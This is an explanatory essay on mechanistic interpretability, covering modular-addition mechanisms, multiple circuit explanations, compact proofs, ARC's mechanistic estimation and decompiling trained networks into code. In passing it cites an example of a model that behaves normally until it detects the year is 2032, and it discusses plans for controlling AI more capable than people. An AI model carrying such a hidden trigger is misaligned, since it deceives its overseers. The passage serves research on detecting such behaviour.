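LM² is a hard case for the idea that people understand whatever they compile. A reader of the paper can learn what each stage of the compiled circuit does, such as looking up the memory, evaluating a hidden layer or picking the highest score, and can prove that the next character will always be one of the 64. But in one demonstration, the network wrote of a dog named Barnaby: "He wanted to find a new toy in his mouth." The compiled circuit will reproduce that sentence exactly, but a reader can't learn from its design why the network put the toy in the dog's mouth or which weights to change to prevent it.

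Reconstruction has the same problem. Anyone with the compiler and the story network's weights could rebuild the circuit, but there are millions of those weights. Although the training recipe is much shorter, running it again could easily produce a different network.

*Program-as-Weights* (2026) uses the word *compiling* even more loosely. There, a large model turns a task into a small set of weights, which a fixed 0.6-billion-parameter model then runs. The small model performs as well as a prompted 32-billion-parameter model and uses about a fiftieth of the memory. The compiler is itself a learned model, and the tasks are "fuzzy" ones that are hard to write as exact rules. LM², by contrast, has an exact original against which to check every character.

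A defender of compiled systems could object that LM² is beside the point because nobody wrote the story network. They trust compiled systems because a person designed the source. That is reasonable, but it means the understanding comes from the source, not from compilation. An exact compiler preserves what a program or network does, so people who understand the source can use that knowledge to understand the compiled weights, as they can with Tracr's three-line program. Compiling the story network produces an exact copy of a network they already couldn't explain.

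## Networks that learned arithmetic: how far trained weights have been understood

Researchers have had more success explaining much smaller trained networks. Their standard test case is modular addition, in which the count returns to 0 on reaching a fixed number, the modulus. Clock time has a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its method from its weights and activations. They did not decompile the network, which would mean translating its weights into a program.

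The transformer had four attention heads and an MLP with 512 units. Its input was two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign. Each number was represented as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn even that 6 comes after 5 from the examples. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

### Adding by rotation

The network turns numbers into angles. With a modulus of 7, for example, the numbers 0 to 6 sit at equal distances around a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart. That puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1:

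5 → (−0.223, −0.975)

4 → (−0.901, −0.434)

To add the angles, it combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

The point (−0.223, 0.975) is at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. This is correct because 5 + 4 = 9, which is 2 more than 7. The network doesn't need to subtract the 7, since a full turn ends where it began. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line and does not wrap around.

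Finally, the network gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the point it has computed. The right answer scores 1. But with a single circle and a modulus of 113, the answers next to the right one could score 0.998, so a small error might change the winner. The network therefore uses several circles. On one circle each number is one place further round than the last, on another it is two places further, and so on. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

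| Possible answer | Steps of 1 | Steps of 2 | Steps of 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The contributions of all three circles reinforce each other at the answer 2 and largely cancel out at the other answers. The network for 113 uses only five of the 56 possible circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so the contributions at wrong answers cancel less evenly.

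### Evidence from weights, activations and deletions

If the numbers lie on circles, the weights that turn each number into a vector should rise and fall in regular waves as the number increases. Nanda and colleagues broke these weights down into waves of every possible frequency, with each frequency corresponding to one circle. Only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and the rest of the network used five of them. The weights that convert the MLP's activations into scores were almost entirely a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the total size.

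Those ten waves correspond to ten directions in the MLP's activations. If the account is right, each direction should hold the cosine or sine of a sum of angles. These formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variation along each direction. Of the MLP's 512 units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by changing the network. When they replaced the activations of those 433 units with the values from the formulas, accuracy stayed the same, and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose by only 3%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the part of the scores that the account leaves out slightly hurt the network's performance.

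This is unusually good evidence for an explanation of a trained network. It supports both prediction and intervention, and a guarantee is easy to get because a computer can check all 12,769 pairs. Reconstruction also looks possible, because Andrey Gromov has built by hand a simpler kind of network that adds with waves.

The account also partly explains why accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly. The network first memorised its examples, then built the rotation method over about 8,000 passes through the data, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Training penalised large weights, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising, so the penalty then removed the memorised answers and accuracy on new pairs jumped. Nanda and colleagues could track the rotation method's development before the jump by measuring how well the network did using only the five frequencies, but they could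 not predict when the jump would come.

None of this explains why the network ended up with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Because 113 is prime, every circle has all 113 numbers on it in a different order, and all the circles work equally well for addition. The steps presumably depend on the random starting weights, much as the trained AND gate's 2 and 1 depended on the order of examples.

Restricting weights to simpler values does not necessarily make a network easier to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that networks whose weights could take only two or three values tended to learn wave-based methods similar to those of ordinary networks. However, added noise made them appear harder to interpret.

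### Clocks and pizzas

The rotation method is now called the "clock". In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some very similar networks use a different method. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and compared ordinary attention with a version that always gives every position the same weight. To rotate one number by another, a network has to multiply their coordinates. Ordinary attention can do this because the weight it gives each position depends on the input, but fixed attention can only add the two vectors.

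The network with fixed attention takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between the two angles, or directly opposite, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the sum, the network has to identify that line. If t is the halfway angle, the sum is 2t, and the MLP can approximate cos 2t using absolute values, as |cos t| − |sin t|.

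The two methods give slightly different scores. With γ for the angle of a possible answer, the formulas are:

clock score = cos(α + β − γ)

pizza score = |cos((α − β)/2)| × cos(α + β − γ)

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2. On the circle with steps of 1, the factor is 0.90 for the first pair but 0.22 for the second, so a network using the pizza method would produce a much weaker signal for 6 + 3. If the numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, the midpoint is at the centre and the circle gives no information. The network compensates by using other circles, on which the same pairs are closer together.

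To test the account, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle and removed the rest. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. That network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three.

When Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions, networks switched fairly abruptly from one method to the other, and some may have used both. Many seemed to use neither. Among networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer passed a strict test for circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes circles as a robust finding across many studies of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues set a high threshold and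 deliberately varied the design, which may account for much of the difference, but whether a new network adds by rotation still needs checking.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), describes clocks and pizzas as versions of one more general method. A unit that follows a wave is active only for answers in certain positions on its circle, so it narrows the answer to a group of numbers. Units for other circles narrow it to other groups, and the answer is the number that all the groups share.

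The networks' method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks use groups of neighbouring positions instead of exact remainders. The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Results across a wide range of moduli matched this prediction, which helps explain why so few circles were enough for 113.

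Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock method does not arise naturally in training. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and examined all the MLP units for one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these units filled a disc, as midpoints do, rather than tracing the circle expected of a true clock. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of attention gave nearly indistinguishable results.

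If this is right, the original account was wrong about how the network combines the two angles. All the accounts share the circles and the final scoring, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs are also real. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers, their pizza network got 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Someone can treat the networks as the same when describing their general strategy, but needs the finer description to predict which sums a network will answer with the least confidence.

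### Many explanations for one small network

Researchers in that dispute could at least compare the accounts with new measurements. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests would leave a single explanation even after every candidate had been tried. They used a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

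There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One is "at least one input is on, and not both". Another is "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". On the input 1, 1, both intermediate gates in the first version (OR and AND) are on, while both in the second are off. The two versions are therefore incompatible as descriptions of the network's internal computation, although they always give the same answer.

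Researchers commonly look first for a *circuit*, a part of the network that does the task on its own, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Together, these circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations as logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit.

The other common approach starts with a proposed algorithm and searches for units that correspond to its parts. To test a match, researchers swap internal values between runs and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. This test is stricter, but Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

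The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second approach. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity, but the number no longer clearly fell after four gates.

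One response is that a unique explanation is unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which are based on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, they might not care whether another would do as well. This is reasonable for people who only need outputs, but less so for someone who plans to edit a unit, because the explanations differ on what the unit does, and a swap test covers only the kinds of change the researcher thought to try.

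Another response is to ask for better tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a tiny example in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. A alone reproduces the behaviour, and so does B alone, so preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces B to 1, the real output becomes 1, but the explanation that includes only A still predicts 0. Only the explanation with both units passes every test of this kind. Such tests work here because the network has two internal parts. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation either.

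So far, the problem has not disappeared in realistic models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different circuits for the same behaviour also occur in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. A large network has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different subsets add up to nearly the same result, and if the right answer scores well above the alternatives, they all produce it.

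*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. It is unclear how much such circuits differ in substance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study in which circuits with different parts carried out the same computation, but found that its own circuits were not interchangeable.

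Researchers can tell which account of a compiled network its builder intended by checking the formula it was compiled from. A trained network has no such source, so they need another way to compare explanations.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

One way to test an explanation of a network is to see how much it helps prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

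The networks use attention to find the largest number and then copy it. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. For the input 10, 12, 11, 9, the shares are roughly 6%, 71%, 21% and 2%, so the copied mixture is mostly 12. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

Running the network on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) possible inputs and counting the right answers proves its exact accuracy without any of this knowledge. But each extra number in the input would make the proof at least 64 times longer. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs of a *lower bound*, a figure that the accuracy can't be below.

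Their first shortcut checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. In this type of network, each number separately adds to or reduces the lead of the right answer over any wrong one. For the input 50, 20, 7, 30, if 50 keeps its lead when the middle two numbers are both 20, and when they are both 7, it also keeps its lead with one of each. Checking the simpler inputs therefore covers the original, as long as the proof allows for the worst order. The computation grows with the cube of the range of numbers, however long the input is.

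A subcubic proof cannot check every combination of three numbers. It has to treat all the numbers well below the maximum as a group and assume that the most harmful one is present. This gives a useful result only if the network attends little to small numbers whatever the last number is, as the explanation of the mechanism predicts.

Such a proof also must not combine worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10 to the lead when the maximum is even and 0 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The lead is always 10, but a proof that adds the worst case for each part guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of the maximum from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. In the example, this recovers the full 10.

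| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving the averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs take far less work, but they prove less. They also depend on more understanding, which Gross and colleagues measured by counting the numbers that a proof leaves unexplained. Running every input leaves about a billion, one for each possible answer to each input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000.

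The quality of the explanation also affected the result. Several of the shorter proofs assume that attention to a number depends only on that number's size. This assumption was closer to the truth in some of the 151 networks than in others, and in those networks proofs of the same length tended to establish a higher accuracy. The method can therefore penalise an explanation for being wrong as well as for leaving out too much.

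A bound on average accuracy is still a limited guarantee. A network proved to be at least 95.31% accurate could fail on nearly 790,000 inputs, and the bound does not identify them.

### How small errors add up

Gross and colleagues' main obstacle was the part of the weights that looked like noise. The attention pattern is the product of several matrices. Its main component was about 620 times as strong as the next, so a simplified version of the whole pattern was accurate. Simplifying each matrix separately would have made the proof shorter, but when the researchers tried this, they could no longer prove anything useful.

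The errors were small, and in the real network they mostly did not build up, but a proof can't rely on that without justifying it. Suppose a calculation has 100 unexplained errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. The total is typically about 0.1 if the signs are random, but if nothing is known about the signs, the proof has to allow for a total as large as 1. In a deeper network, later layers can multiply the errors of earlier ones, which widens the gap between the typical total and the worst case.

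Compiled networks can avoid this difficulty. In Tracr's letter-counting network, the attention proportions were so close to exact that even the worst-case error was harmless. Nobody designed the trained networks to have such a margin. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why the noise in a trained network does not accumulate.

Later work has applied the approach more widely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers found it, with proof length as a measure of simplicity and the bound as a measure of accuracy. Gross and other researchers have since worked on verified explanations of networks trained on more general mathematical operations, and on compressed explanations of the MLPs in modular-addition networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues provable guarantees for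 automatic circuit discovery.

The original proofs took a lot of human effort for a very simple network, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs did not lead to any new kind of insight. They suggest that future researchers might do better to give up proving what happens in the worst case and estimate what typically happens.

### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, was already developing such estimates, and in 2025 it adopted random sampling as the benchmark for them. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. With n inputs, the expected squared error is the output's variance divided by n, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that a full account of a network's structure should allow an estimate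 at least this accurate with the same amount of computation.

More exactly, ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimating procedure that takes the weights and an explanation and meets this standard. The explanation can be at most about as long as the list of weights. The procedure must also be "mechanistic", meaning it can't rely on untried inputs resembling the ones it has tried.

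For example, suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, so there are about a million combinations, and the explanation implies an average output of 0. The procedure then tries 100 combinations and gets an output of 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to about 0.0001, because the tests cover just 100 of the million cases and the explanation gives no structural reason to expect the same output from the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer.

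This strictness would be worthwhile for failures too rare to show up in a sample. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply them. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Studying the model's weights might reveal this behavior, even though no sample of today's inputs would.

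If the procedure had to answer only one question about the network, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the procedure to answer many randomly chosen questions, too many for the explanation to list the answers.

An algorithm must be able to use the explanation, but people need not be able to read it. ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". In Strevens's terms, someone who had such an explanation would possess it without grasping it. They could estimate how often the network fails, though without a guarantee. Such an estimate is a strong form of prediction, but they might have no idea why the network fails or how to build a better one.

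Unlike a proof, an estimator of this kind can also treat the signs of the 100 small errors in the example as unrelated, and so estimate a total error of about 0.1. This estimate could be wrong, because the errors might be related. ARC responds that any such relation has a structural cause, which someone could add to the explanation.

Finding that cause could be very hard. A later post by a researcher at ARC notes that if someone had obfuscated a network's weights in a way cryptographers believe is possible, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. The plan is therefore to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms. Nanda and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they measured the five frequencies, although they had to analyse the finished network first to know which frequencies to follow.

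The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for networks with random weights. It starts with the averages, variances and higher-order correlations of the inputs and calculates the same statistics for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. For wide networks, its estimates are more accurate than those from sampling. ARC has also started a public contest to improve on the method.

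Trained networks are harder to explain because training creates the structure that the explanation has to describe. ARC has reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which training changes only the second. But the researcher's later post says ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate. It calls good toy examples the next goal and says continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign.

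## Turning trained networks back into code

One response to an unreadable network is to extract what it has learned, write it as an ordinary program, and run the program instead. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make this part of a plan for controlling AI systems more capable than people. They want any powerful deployed system to be conventional software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms but would generally not run them.

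### Are the matrices the problem?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks succeed because of how they learn rather than how they run. Training can calculate, all at once, which way to shift every weight, but a search for Python code has no such guidance, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Once training has found a good algorithm, a network is only one of several ways to run it, and ordinary parallel software could be just as fast.

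They suggest two ways of getting that software. A language model could write it directly, much as physicists can write down how objects fall even though nobody can read their neurons. Alternatively, a second AI system with full access to the trained network could extract the algorithm from the weights.

Proofs are attractive here because they are much easier to check than to find. One standard proof checker has only 300 lines of Python, so people could rely on a proof without trusting the AI system that produced it. Tegmark and Omohundro add that because a computer has finitely many states, if there is no proof that a program always stays within some limit, there must be a way to break the limit, and a capable adversary may find it. They are right, but a proof can exist and still be far too long for anyone to find. Someone also has to write the specification, which is fairly easy for "nobody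 gets in without valid credentials" and much harder for "translate this novel well".

Critics of such plans object that a large network is hard to read because of how much information it holds, not because it is made of matrices. A model that predicts the next word of almost any text needs information about grammar, chemistry, football and everything else that people write about. Any other kind of system that predicted equally well would need the same information, and would probably be about as complicated.

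Matrices may be one of the more readable forms for a learned system. The numbers are all in a file that anyone can copy, rerun and edit, and the layers run in a fixed order. A system of artificial neurons that fired at irregular times, as brain cells do, would be harder to follow. If the weights were physical properties of a chip, reading just one could take a lot of work. Converting a trained network into another form doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. Many networks can be converted into decision trees that give exactly the same outputs, but the trees can be extremely large.

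A supporter of extraction can reply that some of the difficulty comes from the network's form. A chatbot written in ordinary code could store the capital of Australia in one place, and a single edit would change every answer that depends on it. A network may spread that fact over many weights that also do other things. If both sides are partly right, converting a network into code should remove some of the difficulty and leave the rest. Researchers have tried this mostly on tasks where people already know what a good program looks like, so they can see how much the conversion helps.

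### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time. At each step it combines the new item with its *hidden state*, a set of numbers carried over from the previous step. The result is a new hidden state, from which the network calculates an output.

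Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly in tests. One task was to add two binary numbers, given one digit of each at a time, starting from the rightmost. When the researchers plotted 10,000 of the network's hidden states, the points formed four tight clusters. Two bits are enough to label four clusters, so MIPS replaces the continuous hidden state with two bits and records how they change for each possible input. The result is a *finite-state machine*, a table of a limited number of states and the moves between them.

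MIPS then looks for short formulas that reproduce the table. It tries all 24 ways of assigning pairs of bits to the four clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For addition, with the variables renamed, the important lines are:

```
digit = carry ^ s ^ t
carry = carry + s + t > 1
```

The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0:

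| Step | Digits read | Carry before | Digit output | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 0, 0, 1, which is 4 in binary with the units first. The program uses the carrying method that children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the extracted program adds any binary numbers correctly.

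Other tasks involve whole numbers instead of bits. For example, if a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5. MIPS can therefore treat them as the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and then increased by 0.2.

Recurrent networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, and MIPS extracted a correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to infer the programs from examples, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS failed when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as the network that found the most common number in a list did. It also failed when noise put a few wrong entries in the table, even if a person could see the rule from the other entries.

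Some of the code that MIPS can extract is hard to read. One program for adding up the last five numbers in a list starts with its variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. It updates them with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480` and outputs 483 minus d. A second program for the same task stores the last five numbers in five variables, shifts them by one at each step, and adds them up. The two programs are about the same length and give the same answers.

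The two programs differ because a network can store five numbers as five mixtures of those numbers, and the random starting weights affect which mixtures it uses. Michaud and colleagues got the second program by first converting the network into a standard form with the same behaviour but simpler weights. The first program was already in Python, but that did not make it readable.

### Training a network so that it converts

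*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids the problem of messy weights by restricting the network before training it. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream, as in Tracr's compiled networks. Each attention head compares one variable with another and copies a third from a single position. Each MLP is a lookup table with few inputs.

Friedman and colleagues made these all-or-nothing choices learnable by training probabilities for them and gradually pushing the probabilities towards 0 or 1. After training, they took the most probable choices and converted the network directly into Python.

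This method produced programs with more than 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks, using inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. The lowest accuracy was 75.7%, for listing the letters in a string by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. For many tasks, a person could write a perfect program in the same restricted form, so the main problem was probably that training failed to find it.

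The programs it did find were not always what a person would write. A RASP programmer can sort a list with two layers and one attention head. One learned sorting program had about 300 lines, not counting its final table of weights. One of its heads checks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. If there is a 1, the program becomes more likely to output 1 in the first or second position. The program combines many such guesses, which are sensible for short lists, and sorts more than 99% of lists correctly.

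Anyone can trace a single answer through those 300 lines with an ordinary debugger, but it would be much harder to say in general which lists the program gets wrong. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that as such programs grow, they may not be easier to understand than networks, and say that one may have to read them as a collection of separate features instead of a single algorithm.

They also tried a task with real language, labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news reports. Their program did at least as well as an ordinary transformer. Part of its method is easy to follow. For example, it treats a word as more likely to be a place if it comes after "at" or "in". It also sorts its vocabulary into learned categories. One contains Australia, France, Spain and England, while another includes "up", "no", "newsroom" and "Attendance". The code shows how the program uses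 the second category, but not why those words belong together.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed another transformer for this purpose in *Weights to Code*. It performs about as well as MIPS on the discrete tasks the two share and can also handle continuous intermediate values, which MIPS could not.

Other researchers started with networks that were certain to have a short program. Baker, Thurnherr and Riesen, and Langosco and colleagues all tried to recover RASP programs from networks that Tracr had compiled. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that language models translated a Breakout-playing network into Python, but a language model had written that network's weights. These cases can't show whether ordinary training also produces networks with short programs.

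### An exact program for an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for such programs in small transformers that had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and were trained in the standard way. They wrote the programs in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP closer to real attention. In D-RASP, *select* gives each position a score instead of a yes or no, and *aggregate* converts the scores into proportions. A third operation, *project*, uses a variable to score each possible output token.

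The main obstacle is *layer normalisation*, which most transformers apply before attention and before the MLP. It subtracts the average of the numbers in a vector and divides by a measure of their spread. Suppose the token contributes 6 to one of these numbers and the position contributes 2. A fixed divisor of 4 would turn these contributions into 1.5 and 0.5, which could be studied separately. Because the divisor in layer normalisation depends on the whole vector, a change in position can also change the token's contribution.

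Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing these changing divisors with constants has a negligible effect on the network's behaviour. To support this, they cite Baroni and colleagues, who found that extra training can make language models work with constant divisors with little loss in performance.

They prove that if the assumption holds exactly, there is a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs as the transformer. One can write this program down from the transformer's weights. The program also matches the network internally, because a suitably weighted sum of its variables equals the residual stream after every layer.

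The proof uses a separate variable for each term that the network adds together. The program starts with two variables, one for the token and one for the position. An attention head takes a weighted average over earlier positions, and averaging a sum gives the same result as averaging its parts and then adding them. The program can therefore replace the output of one head with two variables, an average of tokens and an average of positions. Heads in the next layer average all of these variables again, so each variable corresponds to one path through the network, such as "the token, moved by head 3 in layer 1 and then by head 2 in layer 2". An MLP can't be split up like this, so it takes all the variables as input and produces one new variable.

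With four heads, a layer that starts with v variables ends with 5v + 1. Starting from 2 variables, the count grows to 11, 56, 281 and 1,406 over four layers. The attention scores need many more lines of code, because each score multiplies two sums. Just as (a + b)(c + d) expands to four terms, v variables at each of two positions give v² pairs, and each head needs a separate *select* for every pair.

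Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into several operations with one input each, since these are easier to interpret. This is an approximation, and it doubles the number of variables again. Their formula for the length of the program gives these totals for networks with four heads per layer:

| Layers | Lines in the exact program | Lines with the MLPs split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 56 |
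| 2 | 612 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 13,606 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 331,700 | 16,201,616 |

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and about 124 million weights. Without the changing divisors in its layer normalisation, the same formula would give an exact program of more than 10²⁶ lines.

An exact program can therefore be as hard to understand as the weights. Each line has a clear meaning, such as "compare the current token with the tokens that head 3 collected". But nearly all of the 331,700 lines for the four-layer network are *select* operations, each with its own table of scores calculated from the weights. For predicting an output or rebuilding the network, the program would be less useful than the original weights.

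The translation is still useful as a starting point. A single number in the residual stream usually mixes many kinds of information, whereas most variables in the program have one entry for each possible token or position. A person can read these variables if there aren't too many of them.

### From 16 million lines to three

To shorten a program, Huang and colleagues give each connection in the network an adjustable gate. If a gate closes, a constant replaces the information that would have passed through it. Training adjusts the gates and constants to keep the output probabilities close to the original network's while closing as many gates as possible. The researchers vary the balance between these two aims to get programs ranging from long and accurate to short and approximate.

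The method avoids writing out all 16 million lines by pruning in stages. It first prunes connections between whole components, and removing a connection eliminates every path that runs through it. It then separates what is left into individual paths and prunes those. Finally, it prunes the pairs of variables that the attention scores compare.

The next step is to replace the remaining operations with *primitives*, simple operations from a prewritten library. One primitive selects positions with the same token as the current one, and another selects the previous position. A third sets the largest entry in a list to 1 and the others to 0. If no primitive fits, the operation keeps its learned numbers and a person has to inspect them. In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of *select* operations, 30% of *project* operations and 19% of MLP operations.

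Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it gives the same answer as the original network on at least 90% of test inputs. If an answer has several tokens, all of them must match. They then choose the shortest program that passes. The average match was 95%.

In the simplest example, they trained networks to output the most frequent letter in a string. A one-layer network had a 56-line program, and a four-layer network had the one with 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to the same three lines, given here with clearer variable names:

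```
shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores = project(inp=shares, op=(inp==out))
answer = softmax(scores)
```

Slides by Huang and colleagues use the string "obro" as an example, which is six tokens with a marker at each end. The empty brackets in the first line mean that pruning left no *select* there, so every position gets equal attention. The line therefore computes each token's share of the input, which is 2/6 for o and 1/6 each for b and r. The second line gives each letter a score based on its own share. The third turns the scores into probabilities, and o gets the highest.

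This program suggests that a small imprecision is more likely to change the answer in a long string, because a lead of one letter is a sixth of the input in "obro" but less than 1% in a string of 150 letters. The one-layer network's accuracy did fall slightly, from 100% on strings of up to 50 letters to 98.4% on the longest ones, although there may be other reasons.

The result was also stable when Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer networks on this task from different random starting weights. Pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program. This is encouraging because Méloux and colleagues had found thousands of incompatible explanations for a tiny network that computes XOR. However, Huang's method searches only for programs of one type, and on harder tasks, networks with different starting weights sometimes gave different programs.

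### Copying, sorting and matching brackets

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) explains several other programs line by line. One network copies a list with no repeated numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. At each position, its program first stores the previous number. To continue after writing 14, it finds the position where the stored number is 14 and copies the list number at that position, which is 23. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, but here the method extracted it automatically.

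The sorting program works in a similar way. After writing 9, it gives the most attention to numbers slightly larger than 9, and the MLP picks the strongest candidate. If there are no larger numbers, attention spreads over many positions, which makes the MLP end the list. No primitives matched these operations, so the researchers had to work out what the operations did from tables of learned numbers. Even so, the account is far simpler than the 300 lines of guesses that Friedman and colleagues got from their restricted network, which had trained only on very short lists.

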